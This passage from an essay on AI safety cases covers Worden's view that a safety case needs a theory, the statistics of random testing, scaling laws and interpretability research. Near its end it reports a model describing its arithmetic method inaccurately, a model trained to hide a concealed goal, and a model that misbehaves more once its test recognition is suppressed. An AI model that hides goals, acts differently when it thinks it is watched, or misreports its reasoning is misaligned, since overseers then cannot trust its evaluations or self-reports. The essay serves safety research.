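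### Whether a safety case needs a theory

Worden holds that a device can have a valid safety case only if engineers have a theory of it that tests have confirmed. In his account, a good theory takes less information to state than the data it explains. Maxwell's equations, for example, fit on a few lines and cover a very wide range of electrical and magnetic effects. But a full theory of a large neural network would have to list billions of connection strengths. More training cannot shorten the list, and the only way to get a prediction from it would be to run the network.

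Tests can do more than he allows. Take his example of the multiplication table of unknown origin. Suppose an engineer gives the table a one-in-a-million chance of being entirely correct, and believes that otherwise 1 per cent of its answers are wrong. A faulty table would pass 120 random tests with probability

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30

so 120 successes should hardly change her mind. It would pass 2,000 tests with probability

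0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

If a faulty table would have many errors, as the engineer assumed, then after the table passes 2,000 tests the odds are more than 500 to 1 that it is correct. But a table with only one wrong answer in a billion would pass 2,000 tests almost as reliably as a perfect one.

Random tests can therefore show that failures are uncommon in cases like those tested, but not that they never happen. Drug regulators accept such evidence because a rare reaction harms one patient at a time. Lee and colleagues would let AI developers use it too. Their forms of safety case allow test results, comparisons with existing systems and records of use, and they expect developers who discover new abilities in a system to revise its case.

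Worden himself thinks some uses of neural networks may be acceptable, such as a self-driving taxi that is safer than human drivers and that nobody can sabotage, or a diagnostic system that does better than doctors in the same circumstances. Even then, he wants an outer device that can block the network's outputs. But a comparison of results, such as a clinical trial, can show that a program diagnoses better than doctors without a theory of the program. His rule is more convincing where a single failure would be intolerable, because no practical number of tests could show that the failure is rare enough.

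### Scaling laws and interpretability

Researchers do have some theory of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Its most successful part is a set of formulas called scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

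Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of text fragments in the training data. The other letters are constants, which the researchers estimated as *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

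Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Other researchers later reanalysed the data and got noticeably different constants, but the general form has held up well. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

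Like the half-life of modafinil, a scaling law predicts one quantity without explaining the mechanism. Developers can extrapolate the loss, but they cannot tell from the loss which abilities a model will have. OpenAI found some of GPT-4's abilities hard to forecast, including one task at which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Cheng notes that Claude Shannon was already studying how well people could predict the next letter of a text in 1948, but no theory between then and 2020 predicted that training models on this kind of task would produce reasoning.

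The loss is also an average, which makes it nearly useless for detecting rare failures. If a model's loss is higher by 10 on one text in a million, the average rises by 0.00001, which nobody would notice.

Interpretability researchers try to find the mechanism by examining a model's internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of patterns in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that became active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers, which is good evidence that the pattern affects what the model writes. In 2025 they traced how a later model added 36 and 59. One set of patterns estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match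 the process they had traced.

These explanations apply only to particular prompts, and the researchers said their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs, and concludes that researchers should try to shrink the most dangerous blind spots instead of seeking a complete explanation. A partial explanation would still be useful, just as knowing heparin's structure was enough for chemists to find the contaminant.

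Anthropic has tested whether partial knowledge can expose a hidden fault. In 2025 it trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams, which could examine the model's parameters and training data, found the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Unlike developers of a new model, all four teams knew there was something to find.

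Interpretability may be most useful against adaptation, since testers need to know how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. While evaluating Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The researchers did not need a theory of the whole model to do this, but they could not be sure they had found every such pattern.
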